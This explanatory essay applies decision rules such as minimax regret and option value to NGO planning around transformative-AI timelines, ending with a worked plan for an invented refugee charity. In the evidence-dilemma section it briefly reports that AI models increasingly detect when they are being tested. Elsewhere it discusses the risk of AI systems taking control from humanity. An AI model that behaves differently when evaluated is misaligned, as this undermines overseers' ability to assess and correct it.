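Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing each result with the best the person could have achieved in the same future. The difference is now called regret, although Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional. Minimax regret means choosing the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The best possible payoffs in the three futures are 8, 5 and 10, which gives these regrets:

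| Strategy | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

C again ranks first, with the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, and no board member rates it more than 0.4 below the best choice. This looks like a strong case for compromise.

### When the compromise does not work

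The case depends on half a budget doing at least half as much good as a whole one. But many projects need a minimum size. A research team may need five specialists before it produces anything useful, and a campaign that can afford to lobby only one of the three ministries involved may change nothing.

Suppose that splitting the budget leaves each part of C too small to work, so that C has a payoff of 2 in every future. Its expected value is then 2, and it ranks last for all three board members. No other probabilities would make C the best choice. Tossing a coin between A and B would give average payoffs of 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5 in the three futures, so at least one of A and B has a higher expected value than C whatever the probabilities.

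C's regrets rise to 6, 3 and 8. A now has the smallest maximum regret, at 7, compared with 8 for C and 9 for B. Savage's version of the rule also allows random choices, and a fair coin toss between A and B would cut the largest average regret to 4.5. But the NGO would still carry out either A or B, and would have to explain to its funders why it chose at random.

Under maximin, however, the NGO would still choose C, because a guaranteed 2 is better than a possible 1. A board that used this rule alone would pick a strategy that achieves almost nothing in any future.

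The rules also differ in how far C's payoffs can fall before C is no longer the choice. If C's original payoffs all fell by 2%, the first board member would switch to A. C would still have the smallest maximum regret until its payoffs had fallen by half, and the best worst case until they had fallen by 80%. An NGO that avoids the argument about probabilities therefore needs to check much more carefully that its compromise would work.

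### Objections to maximin and regret

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is. Even if the NGO were 99% sure that AI progress would accelerate, maximin would select the original C, with a payoff of about 6, over A, with a payoff of nearly 10.

Maximin can also make evidence useless, as Savage showed with the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who follows maximin will replace the ladder however well it does in tests that could be wrong, because a loss of 10 remains possible.

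Minimax regret does better here. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a test is wrong 5% of the time, a person who follows it has an average regret of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.1 when it is sound. Both are well below 2, so the test is worth using. An NGO that expects to learn more about AI should prefer a rule that lets it act on what it learns.

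Maximin is easier to defend when one bad result would force the organisation to close. Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, because the person cannot treat them as one gamble among many. A charity with two months of reserves can reasonably reject any strategy that might bankrupt it, then use another rule to choose among the rest.

Minimax regret can also make the choice depend on an option that nobody wants, a weakness Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with pointing out. Suppose someone proposes D, which spends the entire budget this year on a single campaign and would score 14 if progress accelerates and 0 otherwise. The best possible result under acceleration rises from 10 to 14, so C's largest regret rises from 4 to 8. D's largest regret is also 8, while A's is still 7, so the rule now selects A, and a board member who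 wanted A could get this result just by proposing D.

Savage compared this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. He agreed that the switch would be absurd if the rule were supposed to identify the best option, but said nobody claims that it does. He described the rule as a rough guide for cases where people cannot say what is best, and argued that a fully consistent ranking of options would amount to assigning probabilities to the futures. He also thought such a switch less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was also available. An NGO can limit the problem by listing only options it would seriously consider funding.

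Minimax regret also ignores how likely each outcome is. In the 1950s, Savage imagined an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person following minimax regret would toss a coin to decide whether to take it, though he expected any sensible reader to gladly bet on the petrol engine. By 1971 he was calling minimax rules "ill-founded".

His earlier, limited defence is still useful. He thought the rule acceptable when the largest regret it allows is quite small compared with what the alternatives risk in futures that are more than barely credible. The original C meets this condition fairly well, with a largest regret of 4 against 7 and 9 for the alternatives. When splitting the budget fails, the figures are 7, 8 and 9, so the rule gives the NGO little reason to choose A.

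#### Using the board's own disagreement

Savage also adapted the rule for a group whose members want the same things but disagree about probabilities. Each member works out how far each option falls below the one they think best. The group then chooses the option whose largest shortfall across all members is smallest.

| Strategy | First member | Second member | Third member | Largest shortfall |
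|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

This rule suits a divided board better than ordinary minimax regret because it uses the members' own probabilities. Nobody has to accept an option that seems much worse to them than their favourite. If splitting the budget fails, C's largest shortfall rises to 3.8 and the group would choose A.

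Savage pointed out that the method is undemocratic, because one person's opinion counts as much as an opinion shared by ten. It also rewards people who exaggerate. A board can reduce the first problem by comparing average shortfalls instead, and the second by asking for probabilities before anyone has seen the payoffs.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making to find strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it when planning around a single best estimate of the future would be unsafe.

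The method works in a loop:

1. Use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures, far more than the handful in a published scenario set.
2. Calculate the regret of each strategy in each future, using the different values that the people involved hold.
3. Search for futures in which the leading strategy does badly.
4. Change the strategy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

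Analysts can also divide each regret by the best payoff available in that future. Falling 4 short of a possible 10 is a smaller failure than falling 4 short of a possible 5. On this measure, the original C never falls more than 40% short, while A can fall 88% short and B 90%.

The fourth step is the main advantage over minimax regret, which can only choose from a fixed list. In the NGO's case, the analyst would treat whether splitting the budget works as another uncertainty, giving six futures instead of three. C would have regrets of 3, 0 and 4 if splitting works and 6, 3 and 8 if it does not. The NGO could then redesign C, perhaps by paying another charity to do the work on present harms so that neither team is too small.

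When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, no fixed strategy was robust. They argue that robust strategies are usually adaptive, meaning they change in planned ways as new information arrives.

Robust decision making still requires judgements about likelihood. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include and how much regret is acceptable. Few strategies do well in every future, so choosing one means treating the futures where it fails as less important. The method makes that judgement explicit, so the board can ask forecasters about those futures in particular.

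It also suits cautious organisations better than bold ones. Lempert and colleagues accept that people who are deeply dissatisfied with the present may care most about the few futures in which they could achieve a great deal. An NGO founded to prevent one particular catastrophe could reasonably choose A, even though A achieves little if AI progress stalls. A small charity could probably find most of the serious weaknesses in its plan using a spreadsheet of ten or twenty futures, rather than a million simulated ones.

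### Waiting for evidence

The NGO could wait instead of choosing now. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Companies estimate it for investments such as factories and research, and they get some of the same benefit by trying a new product in one market before selling it everywhere.

Take the first board member's probabilities and suppose that waiting would reveal which future was coming. The NGO could then choose the best strategy for that future, and its expected value today would be:

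0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.1

That is 1.8 more than the 5.3 it would expect from choosing the original C now. It needs to learn only whether progress will accelerate, because B is at least as good as the others in both remaining futures. If its evidence is right 80% of the time, the gain from waiting falls to about 0.9.

These figures assume that waiting does not reduce what an NGO achieves. That is unlikely if AI progress accelerates, because evidence of rapid progress would arrive when there was least time to use it. An NGO that starts A late will achieve less than 10. Even with perfect evidence, waiting is better than choosing C now only if the late start still achieves more than 4, and this comparison leaves out the good that the NGO could have done in the meantime.

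#### Reversible and irreversible choices

Option value is greatest when one choice is permanent and the other is not. An NGO can hire a policy specialist for a year and then change its mind, but it may never rebuild an experienced team it has dismissed.

Releasing an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, is an example of a decision that can't be reversed. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. A developer that delays by six months can still release the model later. This is an argument for delay when the danger is unclear, but delay also postpones the large benefits that open models bring to researchers and to organisations with little money.

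An NGO that wants to influence the release is in a different position, because its chance to do so ends on the day the model comes out. For the NGO, waiting is the irreversible choice. An NGO that waits for clear evidence may feel it is keeping its options open while it loses the most useful ones.

#### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Their report does not recommend particular policies.

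The dilemma is more severe for some risks than others. Solid evidence already exists about AI-generated media and cyberattacks. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers mostly rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Waiting may not bring much better evidence, because AI models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and developers have commercial reasons to keep information private. Neither the sceptics nor the worried forecasters expected the evidence due by 2030 to settle much about existential risk.

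Governments can make the dilemma less severe by getting evidence sooner. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An NGO could campaign for these measures whichever future it expects, because they would help both people who fear that governments will act too late and people who fear that governments will regulate a danger that doesn't exist.

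An organisation can start early on a small scale instead of acting fully or waiting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance (2025)* similarly argues that governments should be able to act early, then scale up and adjust their actions as conditions change. The NGO might spend a tenth of its budget on preparing for powerful AI now and expand later. That tenth has to achieve something on its own, such as training a few staff or building relationships with officials, or it will have the same fault as the failed version of C.

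Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes claim to be adaptive to put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else. An NGO that decides to wait should therefore write down what evidence would change its mind and the date by which it will choose anyway. If the board cannot name any evidence that it could realistically get by that date and that would change its choice, waiting has no option value and the NGO should choose now.

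## Whether NGOs should plan for early or late transformative AI

An NGO that works on AI can prepare for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, or it can start work that will take a decade to produce results. If "early" means by the end of 2030, Toby Ord puts the chance of early arrival at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 50% in his spring forecast. The choice also depends on how much the NGO could achieve in each case.

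People who want to concentrate on early arrival usually rely on four premises:

1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving early.
2. The world would be least prepared for it then.
3. Few people are working on early arrival, so each extra person or pound achieves more.
4. Work that matters only if AI arrives late can wait for people who know more, or for AI systems that can do it.

If the last three are true, work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, meaning it does more good per pound if AI does arrive early. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor test this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare scenarios in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

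### How wide the range of dates should be

Few forecasters would now rule out early transformative AI, but many would also give late arrival a real chance. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, spreading the probability over decades. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, so anyone confident of a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the experts outside it are wrong.

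Each expert's forecast also spans a wide range of dates. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a good deal. Epoch AI collected other leading forecasts that year, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't settle where the middle of the distribution should be. Some experts have better track records or more recent evidence than others, and forecasts from 2023 leave out most of the progress since. Ord repeated his median of 2038 in July, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

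Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, records some of Ord's reasons for expecting transformative AI later. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even a superintelligent system might start work like a brilliant graduate and need six months to 20 years to learn a senior job. Ord still could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

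Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his distribution also leaves room for late arrival. Only 28% of it falls in the current US presidential term, so a campaign that depended entirely on the present administration would leave out the other 72%.

A broad distribution of forecast dates does not let planners pick whichever date suits them. Ord told Wiblin that a town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten. Most organisations have prepared for neither early nor late transformative AI. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the writer titotal, objects that he calls for plans robust to "extreme uncertainty" but mostly criticises the minority he thinks are overreacting to AI, rather than the many who are doing almost nothing.

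### Whether an unprepared world gives an NGO more influence

In MacAskill and Taylor's 2027 scenario, governments and most industries have adopted little AI, and there is no binding international agreement on it. AI would also probably improve faster once it took over AI research, because improving software takes less time than building chip factories. They agree that this makes AI systems more likely to take control from humanity.

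A greater danger gives an NGO more to prevent, but the benefit of preventing it also depends on what would happen afterwards:

benefit = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier outcomes being good. The product is roughly the chance that a future without AI takeover would be close to the best possible.

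| Probability | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

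Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's estimate, and 54% more by MacAskill's. An NGO that could cut the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrives in 2027 to do as much good. The value then falls in the 2045 scenario, mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by then.

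This correction is weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor describe many of the inputs as guesses, and say that 2027 could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on another day. The correction also depends on what the NGO values. An organisation that wants to keep people alive would value preventing a takeover about equally in 2027 and 2035, so it would have little reason to apply the correction.

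They reach a different conclusion about work that improves the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing AI-assisted coups. They tentatively recommend aiming this work at the 2045 scenario, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in that scenario and a takeover would waste the work. However, one of their estimates of the risk of a coup in a dominant United States is 22% in the 2027 scenario and only 7% in the 2045 one. A group that works to prevent coups could therefore have more risk to reduce if AI arrives early.

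### Whether others will do the work

The third premise has some support. If AI arrives late, world leaders and many more researchers will probably have started working on its dangers, so one more organisation will matter less. But an NGO's allies will also have had longer to grow. The effective altruism community, for example, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to MacAskill and Taylor. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. It could achieve more in total, even if each extra pound achieved less.

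MacAskill and Taylor think that people who already know the subject and can start at once have most leverage if transformative AI arrives early, while funders have more if it arrives closer to 2035. If it arrives in 2027, such people would be scarce, and funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well because new organisations take time to recruit and train staff. Closer to 2035, funders might also be able to pay for any number of AI systems to do research.

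A crowded field can still be worth joining. Trevor Levin, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued in *tlevin's Quick takes* in March 2025 that a crowd is some evidence that the work is useful and possible. A newcomer may also be able to improve what others are doing. Another forum user replied that how neglected a field is was still a strong guide to whether to join it.

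Whether early arrival is neglected also depends on the group. Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to it, whereas specialists in AI safety may already be betting on it too heavily. On that view, an NGO that briefs ministers about early arrival meets a need that another research group preparing for 2028 may not.

The fourth premise is true of some research. If AI systems will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, today's work on it adds little. But if there is only a 50% chance of that, and otherwise nobody will do any more work on it, today's work keeps about half its value. Its value falls to about a tenth only if the chance reaches 90%.

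Other work aimed at late transformative AI needs to start now because it takes years, however much labour is available. MacAskill and Taylor give as examples building an AI safety community in China and supporting politicians in junior posts who may later hold senior ones. An AI system might write an excellent briefing for a minister in seconds, but it could not replace the relationship an NGO builds by working with her for ten years.

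### What long projects can achieve

Ord argues for planning beyond 2030 because some projects grow over many years. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples were picked in hindsight because they succeeded, and many new organisations and fields fail. They show that a long project can achieve a lot, but not what a typical founder should expect.

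A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. Another book about AI would therefore keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, though Ord used to think it was too late to write one.

If a project is worthless once transformative AI arrives, and p is the chance that AI arrives before the project produces results, the project has to be 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as good as one that produces results immediately to have the same expected value. That is 1.25 times as good if p is 20%, twice if p is 50%, and five times if p is 80%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI.

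Ord told Wiblin that even a 50% loss is easy to outweigh if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. That is true, but an NGO can rarely tell in advance that a project is ten times better than the alternatives. People also avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made years of work obsolete. He points out that a good bet can still lose, so feeling foolish would not mean the decision was wrong.

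### The reply from those who expect the decisive years soon

The calculations so far treat a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Levin disputes this in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* He accepts that forecasts should be broad, but thinks planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much influence the planners will have then.

Levin takes rough figures for the timing of decisions from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He then multiplies each period's share by his estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

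| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies this to a person choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036, but they would do no useful work in 2027 and 2028. Counting only the share of decisions, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. After weighting for leverage, the job scores 87 and the degree 61. An NGO that spent two years training its staff before starting work would face a similar choice.

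In this example, taking the job is better if work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so Levin's threefold figure is much higher than he needs. But if the degree doubled the person's effectiveness, the two options would be equally good at exactly three times the leverage. The choice depends as much on how much the degree adds as on when AI arrives.

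Levin says his leverage figures may be "totally wrong". He adapted them from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. If the higher figure were 2 instead of 3 and the lower were 1/2 instead of 1/3, the weighted share before 2029 would fall from 44% to 32%. Even his own figures put more than half the weight after 2028, and he suspects that the AI safety field already divides its effort roughly correctly. His argument supports giving the next two years far more weight than their length suggests, but not ignoring the 2030s.

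Greenblatt's figures also imply that some useful work can be done after powerful AI arrives, when governments and companies will still have to decide how to use it. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, but places only 15% of the important decisions before 2029. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts give much earlier dates than Greenblatt's, and anyone who accepts them should expect some of the decisions to come earlier too.

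Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the answer depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and should focus on that scenario, while someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may see hope only if AI arrives late, and should focus on late arrival. On balance, Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of arriving. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's spring distribution and some time between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's.

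### How to divide a budget

A simple formula shows how probability and leverage combine. Suppose early arrival has probability p, and a pound spent on preparing for it does L times as much good, if AI does arrive early, as a pound spent on late arrival does if AI arrives late. Suppose also that each kind of work is useless in the other case. If the NGO spends a share x of its budget on early arrival and every pound does as much good as the last, then:

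expected good = pLx + (1 − p)(1 − x)

The NGO should then spend everything on preparing for early arrival if pL is greater than 1 − p, and on preparing for late arrival if it is smaller. Spending on early arrival therefore requires L to exceed 4 when p = 0.2, but only 1 when p = 0.5.

Usually, the first pounds do more good than later ones, because an organisation funds its best projects first. One common assumption is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good:

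expected good = pL × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

The best division is the one where the last pound does equal expected good on each side, so that pL ÷ x = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − x). Solving for x gives:

best share for early arrival = pL ÷ (pL + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and L = 2, this is 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or one third. With p = 0.5 and L = 2, it is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds.

| Chance of early arrival | L needed to go all in (constant returns) | Best share if L = 1 | If L = 2 | If L = 4 |
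|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 35% | 1.9 | 35% | 52% | 68% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 65% | 0.5 | 65% | 79% | 88% |

With logarithmic returns, differing views about when transformative AI will arrive lead to much smaller differences in how people split the budget. If L is 2, someone who raises their probability of early arrival from 20% to 50% should double the share of the budget for early arrival. With constant returns, they would move the entire budget from late arrival to early arrival.

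The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Work that helps in both cases.** If preparation for early arrival keeps half the value of late work when AI arrives late, the L needed to go all in at p = 0.2 falls from 4 to 2.
- **Later changes of plan.** An NGO can divide its budget again each year. Delaney thinks it is easier to move from early work to late work than the reverse, because late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. Movement building is an exception, since nobody can rush it at the end.
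- **The value of success.** L has to include what a success is worth. If an NGO accepts MacAskill's estimate that preventing a takeover is worth about 1.5 times as much in 2035, an L of 2 becomes 1.3, and the best share at p = 0.2 falls from a third to a quarter.
- **Minimum sizes.** Logarithmic returns make the first pound on each side enormously valuable, so the formula always recommends some of both, even when half a budget is too small to achieve anything.

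It also leaves out what everyone else is spending, which for a small NGO may matter more than anything on the list.

### One NGO and the whole field

Suppose the organisations working on AI risk spend £100 million a year between them, half on early arrival and half on late. If p = 0.2 and L = 2, the formula gives about £33 million for early arrival, so the field is spending too much on it. The next pound would do twice as much expected good if spent on late arrival. An NGO adding £1 million should therefore spend all of it on late arrival, which would do about 20% more expected good than spending one third on early arrival and two thirds on late. If only £20 million of the £100 million were going to early arrival, the NGO should spend its whole £1 million on early arrival.

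The formula therefore describes the balance the whole field should aim for. A small NGO helps most by moving the field towards that balance, which usually means planning for either early or late transformative AI rather than both.

Organisations also have different strengths. For example, one NGO might have contacts inside AI companies, and another might run university courses. In a year, the first could produce 10 units of early work or 4 of late work, and the second could produce 3 of early work or 9 of late. If both divide their time equally between early and late work, together they produce 6.5 units of each. If each does only what it is best at, they produce 10 units of early work and 9 of late.

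Ord reaches a similar conclusion in his interview with Wiblin. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, but doesn't think every person has to hedge. Delaney would have staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and school pupils on later dates, even if they all believed the same forecast. Large funders have more reason to spread their grants across different dates, because those grants can change the balance of the field.

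Specialising in early or late arrival requires some knowledge of what others are doing, and nobody seems to have good figures. Ord is unsure how the field divides its effort, and Delaney suggests that someone should find out. Specialising also works only if another organisation will cover the other case. A research group can leave late arrival to its peers, but a charity that is its clients' only source of help has no one to cover the case it leaves out.

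### What it costs to name a year

An NGO that tells the public to expect transformative AI in a particular year may lose credibility if the year passes without it. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its writers meant it as an illustration. People who share the writers' concerns but never named a date would also lose credibility, and this would happen while campaigners still had years of work to do.

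The risk of announcing a specific year is easy to underestimate. Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave 2028, his most likely year, a 27% chance, so an NGO that announced it would have had a 73% chance of looking wrong. At those odds, the announcement would be worth making only if a wrong date would do less than 37% (0.27 ÷ 0.73) as much harm as a right one would do good.

Staying silent is also risky, because a government that receives no warning is less likely to prepare. An NGO can give a warning without naming a year. For example, it can say that there may be a one-in-four chance of transformative AI within two years, but that it could easily take ten. If it does take ten years, the NGO can point to its original statement.

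Broad statements also last longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back towards earlier dates. A campaign based on the average expert's date would have had to change its message twice within months, and people who heard both versions might not have trusted either.

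### Which work pays off in both cases

The table gives examples from Delaney and from MacAskill and Taylor.

| When AI arrives | Work that pays off most |
|---|---|
| Early | Governance inside AI companies, detailed safety plans that use existing techniques |
| Early or late | US government policy, safety research that also builds a research community |
| Late | Outreach to students, movement building, AI policy in China and middle-sized powers |

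Ord told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

Although a pause in AI development makes sense at many levels of capability, the best way to campaign for one depends on when transformative AI arrives. *Enough about AI timelines* gives a pause as its main example of a "timeline-robust" intervention, and argues that people should pick such an intervention and spend less time on forecasts. But if transformative AI arrives by 2028, campaigners have to persuade the governments now in office. If it arrives in the late 2030s, they might do better to build a mass movement first, and Ord thinks unemployment could by then have made slowing AI popular with voters.

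The arrival date of transformative AI often matters less to NGOs outside the AI field. A housing charity that confirms changes of bank details by telephone and tests its backups protects itself against AI that criminals already have, so these precautions are useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late. The date matters more to an employment charity choosing between a six-week course and a three-year qualification for office work. If AI can do those jobs by 2029, people on the longer course will have spent three years on a qualification that employers no longer need.

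## How an NGO can build forecast uncertainty into its plan

An NGO can plan around disputed forecasts by testing its strategy against several possible futures, funding now what helps in all of them, and deciding in advance what evidence would make it change course. Two guides from 2026 explain most of this method. They are less helpful on how to handle a threat that appears in only one future but would be very damaging there, and on how to set the exact threshold of evidence for acting.

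### The method in current guides

The International Civil Society Centre's *Anticipating Futures*, published in June 2026, is for organisations that want to test an existing strategy against possible futures. An organisation starts with about four scenarios and divides its strategy into 5 to 15 components, each a broad aim rather than an activity. The Centre strongly recommends including a severe disruption among the scenarios, because people tend to imagine only small changes. It points out that COVID-19 and the dismantling of the American aid agency USAID did more damage to NGOs' strategies than any gradual trend.

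Staff then work through five exercises:

1. **Artefacts.** Small groups write a diary entry or news story from inside each scenario, to get used to thinking about it.
2. **Wind-tunnelling.** Groups score every component in every scenario. A plus means it still works, a slash means it partly works and a minus means it doesn't. They keep components with mostly pluses, drop those with mostly minuses and adapt the rest.
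3. **Morphing.** Staff vote on whether to prepare for all the scenarios, work towards the one they prefer or prepare for the worst. They then rewrite the weak components and invent any that are missing.
4. **Backcasting.** Senior staff describe success at the end of the plan and work backwards to what has to be in place at each stage.
5. **Monitoring.** Two to five people meet for half an hour to check progress and look for signs of change.

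The exercises take eight or nine hours in total, spread over several weeks or months, and the leadership reviews the strategy again within a year.

The Centre tells facilitators to treat all the scenarios as equally plausible and to avoid arguing about which is most likely. This helps participants find weaknesses because they can't dismiss an unwelcome scenario as unlikely. But the best strategy can depend on the probabilities, as the payoff example showed, so a board should consider them after the scoring is finished and before it divides the budget.

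The United Nations Development Programme's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026) is more useful for deciding when to act. Teams rate each trend by how much it matters to their work and how uncertain its direction is. If an important trend has a clear direction, they adapt to it now. If its direction is unclear, they imagine two or three ways it could develop and look for changes that would help in all of them. They delay other changes until an early warning sign appears, and a named person watches for each sign.

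UNDP also sorts risks by how much the organisation can influence them. A charity can redesign its own payments to prevent fraud, but it can only watch for a recession and prepare a response. For most charities, AI progress is like the recession, because their clients face harms that mainly developers and governments can prevent.

### A three-year plan for an invented charity

The example here is an invented aid charity with 80 staff that supports refugees in three countries. It sends cash by mobile phone to 9,000 families, gives legal advice, trains people for work and reports on abuses. Of its £6 million annual income, £3.6 million comes from grants restricted to particular projects, £1.8 million from regular donors and £0.6 million from other sources. Its new plan runs from January 2027 to December 2029.

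It tests the plan in four futures:

- **Plateau:** AI stays at its late-2026 level, though more organisations use it.
- **Cheap agents:** Anyone can download a model better than today's best, and criminals run thousands of scams at once.
- **Rapid automation:** AI takes over most office work from 2028, and many donors lose their jobs.
- **Restricted access:** Governments stop foreign organisations from using the best models.

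| Component | Assumption that AI could break | Plateau | Cheap agents | Rapid automation | Restricted access | Verdict by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice in person | Clients still need a human adviser | + | + | + | + | Keep |
| Cash by phone | Families can recognise a genuine call | / | − | − | / | Adapt |
| Reports on abuses | Officials believe photographs and testimony | / | − | / | / | Adapt |
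| Data-entry course | Employers hire people to do this work | − | − | − | / | Drop |
| Regular giving | Donors can afford to give | + | + | − | + | Keep |
| AI translation of case notes | Suppliers serve staff abroad | + | + | + | − | Keep |

The verdicts on regular giving and AI translation are too reassuring. Each has three pluses and one minus, so under the counting rule the charity would leave both alone. But the minus for regular giving could cost the charity hundreds of thousands of pounds in donations, and the one for translation could suddenly leave caseworkers unable to read their own files. Counting gives every minus the same weight, so the charity should write beside each one what it would lose and how quickly.

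The morphing exercise only partly corrects this. If staff choose to prepare for all the futures, they adopt every change proposed for the worst one and vote on the rest. If the charity has named Rapid automation as the worst case, this protects it from a fall in donations, but proposals for dealing with the loss of translation would have to compete for votes. Like maximin, adopting every worst-case proposal also ignores how likely that case is.

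#### What to pay for now

Next, the charity separates actions that are useful in all four futures from bets that are useful mainly in one or two.

| Action | Cost over three years | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Call the number on file before changing payment details | £60,000 | All four |
| Keep original files and witness details for every photograph | £30,000 | All four |
| Contract a second translation supplier, and practise working without AI twice a year | £25,000 | All four, but most in Restricted access |
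| Replace the data-entry course with care and repair apprenticeships | £200,000 | All four, but most in Rapid automation |
| Open an advice service for people who lose office jobs | £300,000 | Rapid automation |

The first three together cost £115,000, less than 1% of the charity's income over the period, and the board can approve them without agreeing on a forecast. The second supplier would also help during an ordinary outage or after a price rise. It should be based in a different country from the first supplier, or the same government order could cut off both.

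The advice service may turn out not to be needed, so the charity could delay most of the spending. It could spend £15,000 now on designing the service and finding a partner, and open it only if office jobs start to disappear. If this preparation cuts the time needed to open from eight months to two, clients would get help six months sooner than without it. If the job losses never come, the charity would lose £15,000 rather than £300,000.

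Backcasting, or planning backwards from a goal, shows which decisions are urgent. The first apprentices need to start in January 2028 to finish by December 2028. Employers therefore have to sign up by September 2027, and the funder of the current course has to agree to the change by June 2027. The charity's first task is to write to that funder in January 2027, long before anyone knows how fast office work will change.

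#### How much to hold in reserve

The reserve has to cover lost income until the charity can reduce its costs:

reserve = monthly loss of income × months until savings take effect + one-off costs

Suppose donations fall by 30% in the Rapid automation scenario, a loss of £540,000 a year, or £45,000 a month. The charity might need three months to be sure the fall is real, two for the board to agree on cuts and four for staff to work out their notice. Over those nine months it would lose £405,000. Adding £85,000 for redundancy payments and £60,000 to replace money stolen from families brings the total to £550,000, or nearly three months of unrestricted income.

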